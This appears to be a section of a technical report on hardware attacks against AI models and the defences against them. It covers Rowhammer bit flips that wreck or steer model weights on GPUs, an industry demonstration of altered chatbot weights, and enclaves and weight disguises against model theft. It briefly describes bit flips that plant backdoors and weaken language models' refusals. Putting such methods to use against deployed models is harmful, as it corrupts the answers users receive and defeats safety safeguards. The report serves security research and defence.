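Horváth and colleagues also suggest a defence with less overhead for 16-bit networks. If the chip starts each running total from the neuron's added constant instead of from zero, the attacker has to guess that constant and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. They say metal shielding would stop measurements from a distance, but an owner can open the device.

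Most of these defences require changes to the chip or its basic software, so they don't help products already on sale. In *No TPU Left Behind* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues describe a defence for one such product, the Edge TPU, a Google accelerator whose layer settings they had earlier extracted. They train several versions of each layer's weights so that any combination works, and the device picks a version of each layer at random on every run. An attacker who averages many traces therefore mixes signals from different weights.

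The Edge TPU cannot choose between instructions as an ordinary processor does, so for some layers it has to calculate every version, multiply the unwanted results by zero and add everything up. These extra calculations are a large part of the overhead.

| Model | Versions of each protected layer | Accuracy, before and after | Time per run | Model size | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer digit reader | 2 | 96.6%, 97.2% | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
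| Two-layer digit reader | 8 | 96.6%, 96.1% | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| Six-layer photograph classifier | 2 | 72.4%, 71.9% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers protected | 3 | 87.4%, 87.1% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | 2.7 times |

Kurian and colleagues measured the benefit with a standard test that compares traces of one repeated input with traces of random inputs. A score above 4.5 means the signal leaks information. With two versions, the score for the digit reader's second layer fell from 312 to 101. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker would need roughly nine or ten times as many traces to get an equally clear signal. The first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152.

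With eight versions trained to differ as much as possible, scores for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, while those for the first layer still reached 42. That test used a fifth as many traces, which by itself lowers the scores.

The weak result in the first layer is a concern because attackers can reach that layer most easily. Kurian and colleagues attribute it to signals from the input, which their defence does not hide, so the weights there may be safer than the score indicates. On EfficientNet, protection cut the first layer's score by 71.4%. The team did not try to steal weights from the protected models, so it is unknown how much more work an attacker would have to do.

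A developer shipping a language model would find it hard to justify a defence that makes the model run three times slower to stop an attack that nobody can yet carry out, especially if the device's owner can copy the weights from memory with software. Such defences make more sense for small networks on microcontrollers and simple accelerators, provided that the developer has already stopped software from extracting the weights.

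## Changing a model's weights through hardware faults

An attacker may be able to make a device misbehave by changing a few of its model's weights, without having to read them. A hardware fault can change weights even in memory that the attacker's software has no permission to write to. Most research concerns the simplest fault, a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse.

### What one flipped bit does

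The damage depends on how the model stores its weights. The 16-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in binary. It uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the number's magnitude), and ten for the digits.

| Bit that flips in a stored 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Last digit bit | About 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

The top exponent bit stands for 16 doublings, so switching it on multiplies 0.5 by 65,536. That bit is off in every number between −2 and 2, and most trained weights are much smaller than that. In the small layer from the start of this report, the same fault would change the weight 0.13 to about 8,520. With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the first output would rise from 0.37 to about 25,560. The second output would still be 2.60, but it would have little effect on the next layer compared with the first.

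Quantized weights cannot change this much, because one bit flip moves an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps and a 4-bit weight by at most eight. For example, with a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 3, a stored 28 represents 0.50. Flipping its top bit gives −100, which represents −2.06. This error is large, but a network with millions of weights may well still work despite it.

An attacker usually needs several well-chosen bit flips to ruin a quantized network, but one can be enough to ruin a 16-bit network. Language models on phones are mostly quantized, so the most dramatic published results, which come from 16-bit networks, may overstate the danger to them.

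### How the faults arise

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row so often between refreshes that electrical interference speeds up the leak in nearby rows, and some of their bits flip. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that the errors appear in memory the attacker has not directly accessed. The attacker only has to run a program on the machine, without using tools or touching the hardware.

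Memory makers responded with a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed it by exceeding that limit.

Other methods usually require the attacker to handle the device. A brief drop in a chip's supply voltage slows its circuits, so the chip may store a result before the calculation has finished. An electromagnetic pulse creates stray currents in the part of the chip beneath it. A focused laser releases charge in the silicon and can disturb a much smaller area, but the attacker normally has to open the chip's package first. Voltage and electromagnetic faults tend to disrupt whatever the chip is doing at that moment, so they are better suited to getting past a security check, as the Berlin team did with Tesla's computer, than to changing one chosen weight among billions.

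A flipped bit in working memory stays wrong until something overwrites it. The file in storage is still intact, so reloading the model repairs the damage.

### From simulation to a real graphics card

Researchers have studied deliberate faults in neural networks since about 2017, at first mostly in simulation. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped bits in software and found that a single flip could cut a network's accuracy by up to 99%. Almost half of the weights were vulnerable to damaging flips. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan used Rowhammer to flip a chain of targeted bits in real computer memory, which ruined quantized networks.

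Those Rowhammer attacks targeted the main memory of ordinary computers, but large models mostly run on GPUs, which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. After testing each of four memory banks (sections of a memory chip) for 30 hours, they had found eight bits they could flip.

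They then used four of these flips, one at a time, against five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The table gives the results for one of the two flips that hit the top exponent bit.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

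The test pictures fall into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. News reports usually gave the result for ResNet50, whose accuracy fell from 80% to below 1%. The other damaging flip had much the same effect. The remaining two flips hit digit bits and lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each network, which took about half an hour. Each attempt shifted the network's position in memory by a random distance, so that the weak bit fell on a different weight. Eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the accuracy on average. The same attack did little to networks with 32-bit weights, because none of the flips landed on the bit that matters most. Lin et al. would have had to search more banks to find a flip that did, and they expect that such a search would succeed.

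The attacker in *GPUHammer* shares a GPU with the victim. Some cloud services let several customers take turns on one GPU, and one customer's data can stay in memory while another's program runs. The attacker also has some influence over where the victim's network is stored in memory, and error correction is switched off. On a phone, the nearest equivalent would be a malicious app that shares memory with someone else's model.

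### Wrecking and steering

The attack in *GPUHammer* destroys a model's accuracy but does not let the attacker choose what the model outputs instead. This kind of damage is relatively easy to cause in a 16-bit network because many different weights are suitable targets. However, people will soon notice a camera that suddenly misidentifies almost everything, and restarting it fixes the problem.

Steering a model means changing particular answers while leaving the rest alone, so that nobody suspects tampering. The attacker has to find a small set of weight changes that does this, and the memory has to have weak cells where those weights are stored. Many cells flip in only one direction, which rules out some changes. Finding the right weights generally requires a copy of the model, so keeping the model secret gives some protection against steering, though not if it is built on public weights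 or the attacker can copy it from another unit of the same product.

Researchers have nonetheless used bit flips to change models' behavior in some settings. Lin and colleagues cite work that used them to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a signal that the attacker chooses. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2025) weakened language models' refusals by changing a small number of bits.

Someone who owns the device and can edit the model file has no reason to use hardware faults, because retraining the model is simpler. Faults matter more when an attacker can run a program on another person's machine but has no permission to edit the model.

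### Taking over the whole machine

Three more papers on GPU Rowhammer, *GDDRHammer*, *GeForge* and *GPUBreach*, appeared in April 2026. Their main target was the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use, rather than the weights. Flipping bits in these records can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else, and all three teams went on to gain administrator rights over the host computer.

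The main obstacle was the IOMMU, which restricts which parts of a computer's main memory a GPU can reach. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* worked only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default setting according to Schneier (2026) in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. *GPUBreach* worked with it enabled.

With these results, an attacker no longer needs a weak memory cell at the location of the weight they want to change. A program that can write anywhere in GPU memory can replace a weight with any value, and one that can read anywhere can copy the model. The attacker then has roughly the same access as an owner with full software control, and largely avoids the difficulty of steering the model through individual bit flips. A secure enclave could still block this access if the device uses one for the model.

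### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA responded to *GPUHammer* in July 2025 with a security notice that advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). According to The Hacker News' *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA also said the risk varied with the memory, platform and system settings. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025) covered the notice within days of the demonstration.

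ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct errors. A crude version would store every bit three times and take a majority vote. A 1 stored as 111 would survive one flip, but if two flips turned it into 100, the hardware would "correct" it to 0. Real codes need far fewer extra bits but also have a limit. The one on these NVIDIA cards corrects a single flip in a block of data (probably 16 bytes) and detects two, but three flips in the same block can get past the code.

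Error-correcting code (ECC) was enough to stop the attacks known in 2025. Switching it on slowed the machine-learning programs that Lin and colleagues tested by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. Although these losses are modest, many systems leave ECC off by default, and some cloud companies let customers disable it.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then caused far more flips on the A6000 with ECC off. Earlier attacks had used many of their accesses as decoys to divert the memory's defences. *GPUThor* concentrates more of the accesses on the rows that cause the flips.

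| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an RTX A6000 |
|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* (2025) | 16 |
| *GeForge* (2026) | 18 |
| *GPUBreach* (2026) | 45 |
| *GDDRHammer* (2026) | 758 |
| *GPUThor* (2026) | 114,488 |

*GPUThor* reports 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, but this compares its results on the RTX A5000 with theirs on the A6000, a less vulnerable card. On the same card, the improvement is about 150 to 7,000 times. That is still enough to change what ECC can be expected to do, because with so many flips, some will fall in the same block by chance. Across four kinds of card, Lin and colleagues caused roughly 190,000 flips in the banks they tested. They found 387 blocks with two flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two blocks with three.

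They tested ECC only on the A6000. Hammering the card produced about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one crashed every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud machines found, the GPU would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day.

The team also gained administrator rights with ECC on. Preparation took about four days and the attack itself less than two minutes. One error that flipped three bits went undetected, and the attack using it worked even with the IOMMU enabled. The team could also use errors that flipped two bits, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one, but that attack required the IOMMU to be off.

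The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gives control of the host on all four cards with ECC on. That goes beyond the paper, since three of the four cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer ECC. The Next Web also dates NVIDIA's second security notice to 21 August 2026, almost four months after the researchers told the company.

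ECC still gives weights some protection after *GPUThor*, because the hardware would still correct single flips like those in *GPUHammer* before they could do any harm. With ECC on, the *GPUThor* experiments caused crashes and gained control of the machine, but none altered a model's behaviour by flipping its weights directly. An attacker who only wants to make a model unavailable, though, may be able to do so by causing a crash every hour.

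Lin and colleagues suggest memory chips that count the accesses to each row, and stronger error-correcting codes (ECC), which would take more memory and bandwidth. NVIDIA's newer server GPUs can confine an error to the program that caused it, so other customers' programs keep running. This helps against crashes but not against errors that ECC doesn't detect.

### The research behind CNN's report

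Many people first heard about altered weights in October 2026, when CNN published *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Lyngaas (2026) reported that attackers could hack the hardware that major AI models run on. The research came from Eclypsium, which sells protection for hardware and its built-in software (firmware). NVIDIA took part in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

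*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes an attack on the firmware and software of the computer that runs the model, and identifies that computer as the easiest target. Despite the headlines, the attack does not appear to involve a physical fault. Once a model is in memory, any component with enough privileges can change it. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's report as calling this an "integrity gap" between the model that passed its checks and the one producing the answers.

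*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two demonstrations. In one, the researchers remotely altered weights to raise the probability a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. According to Geller, Eclypsium's report also raises the possibility of nudging a model that writes software towards insecure code.

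These are examples of steering, and far subtler than the collapse of an image classifier. But the attacker starts with privileged access, which is the hard part of most attacks. With that access, the attacker can write whatever values are needed. An NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in arguing the opposite, although two independent hardware specialists reportedly endorsed its findings. Both companies could be right if the protection works but many operators have not switched it on.

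Eclypsium says the problem is not specific to NVIDIA. Any robot, edge server or other device that checks a model only when loading it has the same gap.

### Phones and Jetson boards

The GPU experiments used real hardware, but mostly workstation and server cards. Results varied widely even among cards with the same type of memory.

| Memory | Hardware | Flips found |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Yes |
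| GDDR6 | A10, laptop RTX 3080, L4, L40 and newer workstation cards | No |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No |
| HBM2 and HBM2e, stacked memory for servers | A30 and A100 | No |
| LPDDR3, low-power memory | Phones, in research from 2018 | Yes |

A "no" means only that these attacks failed. The A10 belongs to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards, so differences between memory chips or their defences may matter more than the GPU. The A100's memory chips also have built-in error correction, which could hide single bit flips from the researchers.

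Neither *GPUHammer* nor *GPUThor* covers NVIDIA's Jetson boards. These boards use low-power memory, as phones do, so findings from phones are probably a better guide to them than findings from workstation cards.

Rowhammer attacks on phones predate those on GPUs. *Drammer* (2016) used Rowhammer to gain higher privileges on mobile devices, and *Grand Pwning Unit* (2018) used a phone's built-in graphics processor to flip bits in the phone's memory. Low-power memory may also be easier to disturb. In laboratory tests that Lin and colleagues cite, a flip took 139,000 accesses in DDR3, an older kind of computer memory, 10,000 in its successor DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, which many phones use. The A6000 needed at least 12,300.

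But neither phone attack altered a neural network. Later phones have better defences, and their language models usually have 4-bit weights, which limit the damage from any one bit flip. The evidence supports taking memory faults on phones seriously, mainly because a malicious app could use them to gain control of the device. It does not yet show that flipping bits in the weights of a phone's language model can usefully change the model.

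### Checking that the weights are intact

A developer can protect a model file with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The developer signs the hash, and the device recalculates it before loading the model. This would catch an altered file, including one with the hidden fault that Huang and colleagues describe, unless the attacker has also tampered with the software doing the check.

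It would not catch a flip that happens afterwards. The device could keep checking the copy in memory, but each full check of a 2 GB model requires reading all 2 GB again, which takes time and power. Any answers the device gives between checks could come from altered weights. Frequently checking only a few important layers would take less time and power but leave the other layers exposed. An attacker with administrator rights can turn the checks off, unless they run somewhere the main operating system cannot reach.

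Researchers have also proposed defences inside the model. Lin and colleagues mention checksums, which are simpler fingerprints, and "honeypot" neurons, decoys that draw an attacker's changes to a place the system monitors. Operators can also look for a sudden rise in errors corrected by ECC, which could reveal a Rowhammer attack in progress, although Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

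Even correct weights do not guarantee identical behaviour. CertiK, a security company, reported in November 2026 that the same weights can behave differently on different chips. One ordinary cause is rounding. Suppose two chips keep three significant digits and add 52.3, 0.04 and 0.04. A chip that works from left to right gets 52.3, because each 0.04 is rounded away. A chip that adds the two small numbers first gets 0.08, and then 52.4. Over many layers, such differences can occasionally change a model's answer.

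This complicates the most obvious alternative to checking the weights, which is to compare the model's answers to test questions with the developer's. If the device's chip differs from the developer's, a small discrepancy might come from harmless rounding or from tampering. A loose comparison could miss a subtle change, and a strict one would raise false alarms. The developer would need reference answers for each kind of chip, and even those would reveal only changes that affect the answers to the test questions.

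## Encryption and secure enclaves for models on devices

Many of the software attacks described earlier succeed because the device has to decrypt a model before running it. Secure enclaves are meant to prevent these attacks by decrypting the weights only in an area that the device's other software cannot read.

### How an enclave protects a model

Most phones already contain an enclave. Its uses include protecting the stored face data that unlocks the phone (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey) and copy protection for video (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, *AgenTEE*, 2026).

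On phones with TrustZone, the processor switches between a normal state and a secure state. The main operating system and ordinary apps run in the normal state. A separate circuit checks each memory request and refuses any that come from the normal state for an address in the secure area. Because the hardware enforces this rule, administrator rights over the main operating system are not enough to read that area.

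TZ-LLM, the system that Wang and colleagues built to protect language models with TrustZone, applies this to weights as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a model key. The encrypted file can then stay in the phone's ordinary storage.
2. The phone also stores the model key, encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects. Only the enclave's own operating system can use the second key.
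3. When the phone starts, it checks that nobody has altered the enclave's software.
4. When an app sends the model a question, the enclave's operating system decrypts the model key and gives it only to the program that runs the model. That program decrypts the weights into secure memory.
5. The answer goes back to the app. The enclave erases the weights from any memory that it returns to the main operating system.

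Some developers keep the model key on their own server until the device has shown, through attestation, what software it is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the enclave's software. The server sends a random number, and the chip uses a private key that stays inside it to sign both the hash and the number. The server checks the signature and the number, which stops an attacker from replaying an old response, and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model key so that only the approved program can read it.

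A valid attestation statement shows that genuine hardware started the approved software, but the software may still have flaws, and someone may have attached a probe to the memory chips.

### Why language models strain an enclave

Phone enclaves usually do small jobs, so TrustZone systems typically reserve a fixed amount of secure memory when the phone starts, and other apps cannot use it. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion 8-bit weights needs 8.4 GB, including its working data. Wang and colleagues give 24 GB as the memory limit for commercial phones. Permanently reserving 8.4 GB would leave many phones with too little memory for anything else.

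The neural processor, which accelerates AI models, is usually outside the enclave too. Camera and photo apps need it, so phones assign it to the normal side at start-up, where it cannot read secure memory. A model inside the enclave therefore has to run on the main processor. On Wang and colleagues' test board, the main processor took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) before the model could start generating an answer. The neural processor processed the prompt 12.5 times faster.

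*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that putting a whole model in an enclave can make it up to 50 times slower. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 112 times.

Data centres have largely overcome both problems. Their newer processors can protect an entire virtual computer, and *OTRO* (2026) explains that such an enclave has no fixed size limit. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs extend this protection to computation on the GPU. On Hopper, the protection slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, and the slowdown is close to zero for larger models, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). A hospital or factory could install a server with one of these GPUs, but phones and small robots have nothing equivalent.

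Researchers working on phones and other small devices have therefore tried two approaches. One is to give the enclave temporary use of the neural processor and enough memory while the model runs. The other is to leave most of the model outside the enclave and disguise that part.

### Running the whole model inside

TZ-LLM borrows memory from the main operating system when someone uses the model and returns it afterwards. This is slow if done naively, because TrustZone can protect only unbroken stretches of memory, so the phone first has to move other data out of them. For the 8-billion-weight model, the preparation adds 11.6 seconds. Setting up the software takes 2.3 seconds of this, clearing memory takes up to 4.2, and decryption takes 0.9. Reading the file takes most of the rest.

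Wang and colleagues hide much of the delay by doing several jobs at once. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the enclave can calculate with one layer while it fetches and decrypts the next. After answering, the enclave releases memory only as other apps need it, starting with the last layer, so that any layers still in memory are the ones the next question will use first.

Sharing the neural processor also creates a security problem, because its driver, the software that controls it, has about 60,000 lines of code, far more than Wang and colleagues wanted to trust inside the enclave. TZ-LLM leaves the full driver in the main operating system, where it schedules each job. A second driver inside the enclave, with about 1,000 lines of code, starts the protected jobs.

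Before each protected job, the small driver stops the main operating system from controlling the neural processor and waits for any earlier job to finish. It then gives the neural processor access to secure memory. If it gave access sooner, a malicious job already running could copy the weights out. The small driver also rejects protected jobs that the main operating system tries to repeat or run out of sequence.

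Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board with 16 GB of memory, using four language models ranging from 1.1 billion to 8 billion weights.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A simple enclave that reloads the model each time and has no neural processor | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
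| An unprotected model that loads from storage for each question | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

The simple enclave is a weak baseline, so the second comparison is a better measure of the overhead of protection, which is modest. However, an unprotected model that is always in memory starts much faster when the question is short, by a factor of about 8.5 in the worst case. Keeping some early layers in the enclave between questions narrows that gap but leaves less memory for other apps.

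TZ-LLM's design suits models that use all their weights for every question. It would load every weight even for a model that selects only some of them each time. That would be a serious drawback for a model like Apple's 20-billion-weight one, which fits in a phone's memory only because most of its weights stay in storage.

The main operating system can still see how much memory the enclave requests and how long each protected job takes. Wang and colleagues think this could reveal the model's architecture but not the values of its weights.

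The physical attacks that Wang and colleagues exclude are a much larger gap. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so the weights are readable in the memory chips while the model runs, and someone who reads the chips directly bypasses the circuit that protects the weights.

App developers could not adopt TZ-LLM on their own, because it requires changes to the phone's operating system and enclave. Abdollahi and colleagues also note that outside developers have limited access to existing phone enclaves. *ASGARD* describes an alternative for Arm chips already in use and reports almost no slowdown. The system isolates the model and accelerator in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer within the device.

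### Keeping only part of the model inside

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) explains that running a whole model in a device's enclave looked impractical before these designs, and that splitting the model became the usual approach. The enclave holds the parts the designers consider sensitive, and an ordinary GPU does most of the arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues tested five published designs for choosing which parts of a model to hide in a secure enclave. One design hid the last layer, another the first four layers, and a third the largest 1% of the weights. A fourth hid a random 20% of the layers and multiplied the exposed weights by a secret number. The fifth hid only the simple steps between layers and disguised the weights, which stayed outside the enclave.

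The designers had assumed that a thief would learn little more from the exposed part than from the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues questioned this because developers often start from a public model and train it further on private data. A thief can download the same public model and combine it with the exposed part. In the tests, the thief could also collect the private model's answers to a set of questions less than 1% as large as the original training data.

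Even a perfect enclave leaves those answers available, so the researchers used a fully enclosed model as their baseline. Copies made from the split models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made from the baseline, compared with 4.24 times for copies made from an unprotected model. The splits therefore removed only about 10% to 15% of the advantage a thief gains from seeing the weights.

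Hiding more of the model helped, but the right amount varied with the model and the data, so a developer would have to find it by experiment each time. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to training the model before splitting it, because by the time it is split, private information has already spread through most of the weights.

Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order. The developer leaves the public model unchanged outside the enclave, trains small private additions, and puts all of them inside. In their tests, this was as secure as enclosing the whole model and used less than a tenth as much computation as the earlier splits, with no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues object that developers have to modify their models to use TEESlice, though this is less of an obstacle for those who already add adapters to a public model.

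### Disguising the weights outside

Other designers leave almost all the weights outside the enclave but alter them first. The GPU computes with the altered weights, and the enclave corrects the result.

The safest disguise would add a different random number to every weight, much as masking does against power measurements. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the random number is 7 and the input is 2. The GPU receives 7.5 in place of the weight and returns 15. The enclave subtracts 2 × 7 and gets the right answer, 1. But calculating 2 × 7 takes one multiplication, the same as calculating 2 × 0.5 directly. The enclave therefore gains nothing by using the GPU, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*.

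Practical methods use disguises that take less computation to remove. For example, the enclave can multiply all the weights behind one output by the same secret number. In the small layer at the start of this report, the first output used the weights 0.82, −0.47 and 0.13. If the secret number is 10, they become 8.2, −4.7 and 1.3. For inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the GPU returns 2.7. The enclave divides by 10 and adds the constant 0.10 to get the correct output, 0.37. One division replaces three multiplications here, and it would replace thousands in a language model. The enclave can also shuffle the outputs to hide their original order.

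The weakness is that 8.2, −4.7 and 1.3 have the same proportions as the original weights. Further training usually changes a public model's proportions only slightly. If the public model has 0.80, −0.45 and 0.15 in that position, the proportions of the two sets are still similar despite the scaling and shuffling.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this resemblance to attack five published methods of disguising weights. It tested the attack on BERT, GPT-2 and ViT models, which are small by current standards. The resulting copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made against a fully enclosed model, compared with 1.70 times for copies made from unprotected weights. The paper then proposed ArrowCloak, a disguise that also changes the proportions. Models protected by ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times faster than models run entirely in an Intel enclave, and the accuracy of the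 attack's copies fell to nearly that of copies made against a fully enclosed model.

They also argued that undoing ArrowCloak would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this argument doesn't prove ArrowCloak is secure. The original paper had only rewritten ArrowCloak to resemble the hard problem, which can be done with easy problems too. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve the hard problem.

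Liu and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak in practice. Their rebuilt classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack required the public base model and the disguised weights, but no answers from the private model and no training data. A more complex disguise could reduce the agreement to 48.05% on a test with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. But removing a disguise that complex takes roughly as much arithmetic as the original calculation, which eliminates most of the benefit of using the GPU.

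In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that several published methods of disguising weights, including ArrowCloak and Xiong's LoRO, combine the same few operations and share a weakness. LoRO had looked especially promising because it made a model only 1.49 times slower. Across the methods they tested, stolen copies were on average 1.45 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was inside the enclave. For unprotected weights, the figure was 1.46.

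Their tests included a language model with 1.5 billion weights, which is within the range that phones use. They tested only the disguises, not complete commercial products. They propose two new operations that reduced their attack's success to the level it reaches against a fully enclosed model. However, they did not adapt the attack to the new defence, and they do not claim that the defence is secure in general.

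### MirageNet's decoys

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises image classifiers in a different way. These networks scan a picture with small grids of weights called filters. The method splits each filter into a mixture of shared random patterns and a remainder, then adds decoy patterns and shuffles the order. The GPU applies all of them to the picture, and the enclave keeps the instructions for combining the useful results and discarding the decoys.

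In this table, 1 means that a thief's copy is as accurate as one made against a fully enclosed model.

| Study | Protection | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Five ways of splitting a model | 3.76 to 3.92 | 4.24 |
| *Game of Arrows* | Five earlier disguises | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Several disguises, including ArrowCloak and LoRO | 1.45 | 1.46 |
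| Zheng and colleagues | GroupCover, a slower disguise from 2024 | 1.14 | 2.60 |
| Zheng and colleagues | The *MirageNet* method | 0.56 | 2.60 |

The studies used different models and tests, so each figure is best compared with the one for unprotected weights in the same row. The *MirageNet* method did not reduce accuracy and ran at about 71% of the speed of the same system without the disguise, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

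*MirageNet*'s score of 0.56 means that, in the particular attacks Zheng and colleagues tried, starting from the disguised weights was worse than ignoring them. A thief can always ignore those weights and train a copy from the model's answers, which scores 1 by definition, so the low score doesn't make *MirageNet* safer than a full enclave.

They tested only small image networks and left the attention layers that language models use to future work. Zhou and colleagues did not test their attack on the *MirageNet* method, so we don't know whether it would withstand it. ArrowCloak's history is a reason for caution, since it also performed well against the attacks its designers had in mind. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that earlier disguises for language models are either insecure or slow, and they propose a new one.

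These attacks rely on a public model that closely resembles the private one. They directly threaten anything built like Gemini Nano 4, although in that case a thief gains only the developer's changes to the public model. A company that trains its model from scratch and publishes no similar model is less exposed. But that is little reason to choose a split design if the device can run the whole model in its enclave.

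### Arm's newer design

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) could make it easier to protect models on devices. Like newer server processors, it protects whole virtual machines. A device can create one whenever it has enough free memory and run unmodified software in it. The main operating system and the hypervisor, which manages virtual machines, still allocate memory and processor time but cannot read the protected virtual machine's contents.

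The design also reduces how much software the model's developer has to trust. Android can already run isolated virtual machines, but their protection depends on a hypervisor that Abdollahi and colleagues put at about 300,000 lines of code. With CCA, the developer relies instead on about 27,000 lines of firmware, along with the hardware.

*AgenTEE* uses CCA for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans tasks and calls other software. The model, the agent's own code and any outside apps may come from companies that don't trust one another, so each runs in its own virtual machine. Each machine starts from a public software image that contains no secrets, then opens an encrypted connection to its owner and sends a signed attestation. The model's developer sends the weights only after checking the attestation.

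Abdollahi and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 5.15% compared with running the same parts as ordinary programs. When they published in April 2026, nobody could buy a device with CCA hardware, so they used a prototype that imitates CCA on a cheap development board. They acknowledge that the prototype cannot predict exact performance on future chips.

Wang and colleagues suggest that CCA hardware could encrypt memory to protect against the physical attacks that TrustZone doesn't prevent. But *AgenTEE* excludes physical attacks from its threat model, along with side channels inside the processor. A developer who adopts its design would still need other protection against an owner with laboratory equipment.

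### Releasing weights to a customer's hardware

Attestation is already available on servers, and companies want to use it when they send valuable models to customers who insist on running them on their own machines. Microsoft's September 2026 guidance recommends releasing weights only to approved devices and warns that attestation must cover the accelerator too. If the route to the GPU or neural processor is unprotected, someone who controls the host computer may be able to read or change the decrypted weights, even if the main processor has passed attestation.

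Microsoft's other check, on where the weights came from, requires more than a signature. A signature shows who supplied a file, but not whether an attacker had compromised the computer that produced it. Microsoft therefore recommends requiring the build computer to attest to its state too. The model's developer may also need to protect the software that handles the weights, because a flaw or secret in that software could help a thief.

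In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for controlling when a customer's machine may decrypt a model's weights. The developer sets the conditions, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine that proves it meets them. "WCM protects the model from the customer," the company's chief platform officer told Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

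The exchange follows the attestation steps described earlier. The broker sends a single-use challenge, then checks the signed response from the processor and, if the developer requires it, from the GPU. It also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates used to verify those signatures. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google.

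The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The reference software passes all 91 checks in the accompanying test suite, but the suite uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Pogorelec concludes that passing the suite confirms the code's logic, but that confirming the hardware requires a separate test on the machine that will run the model.

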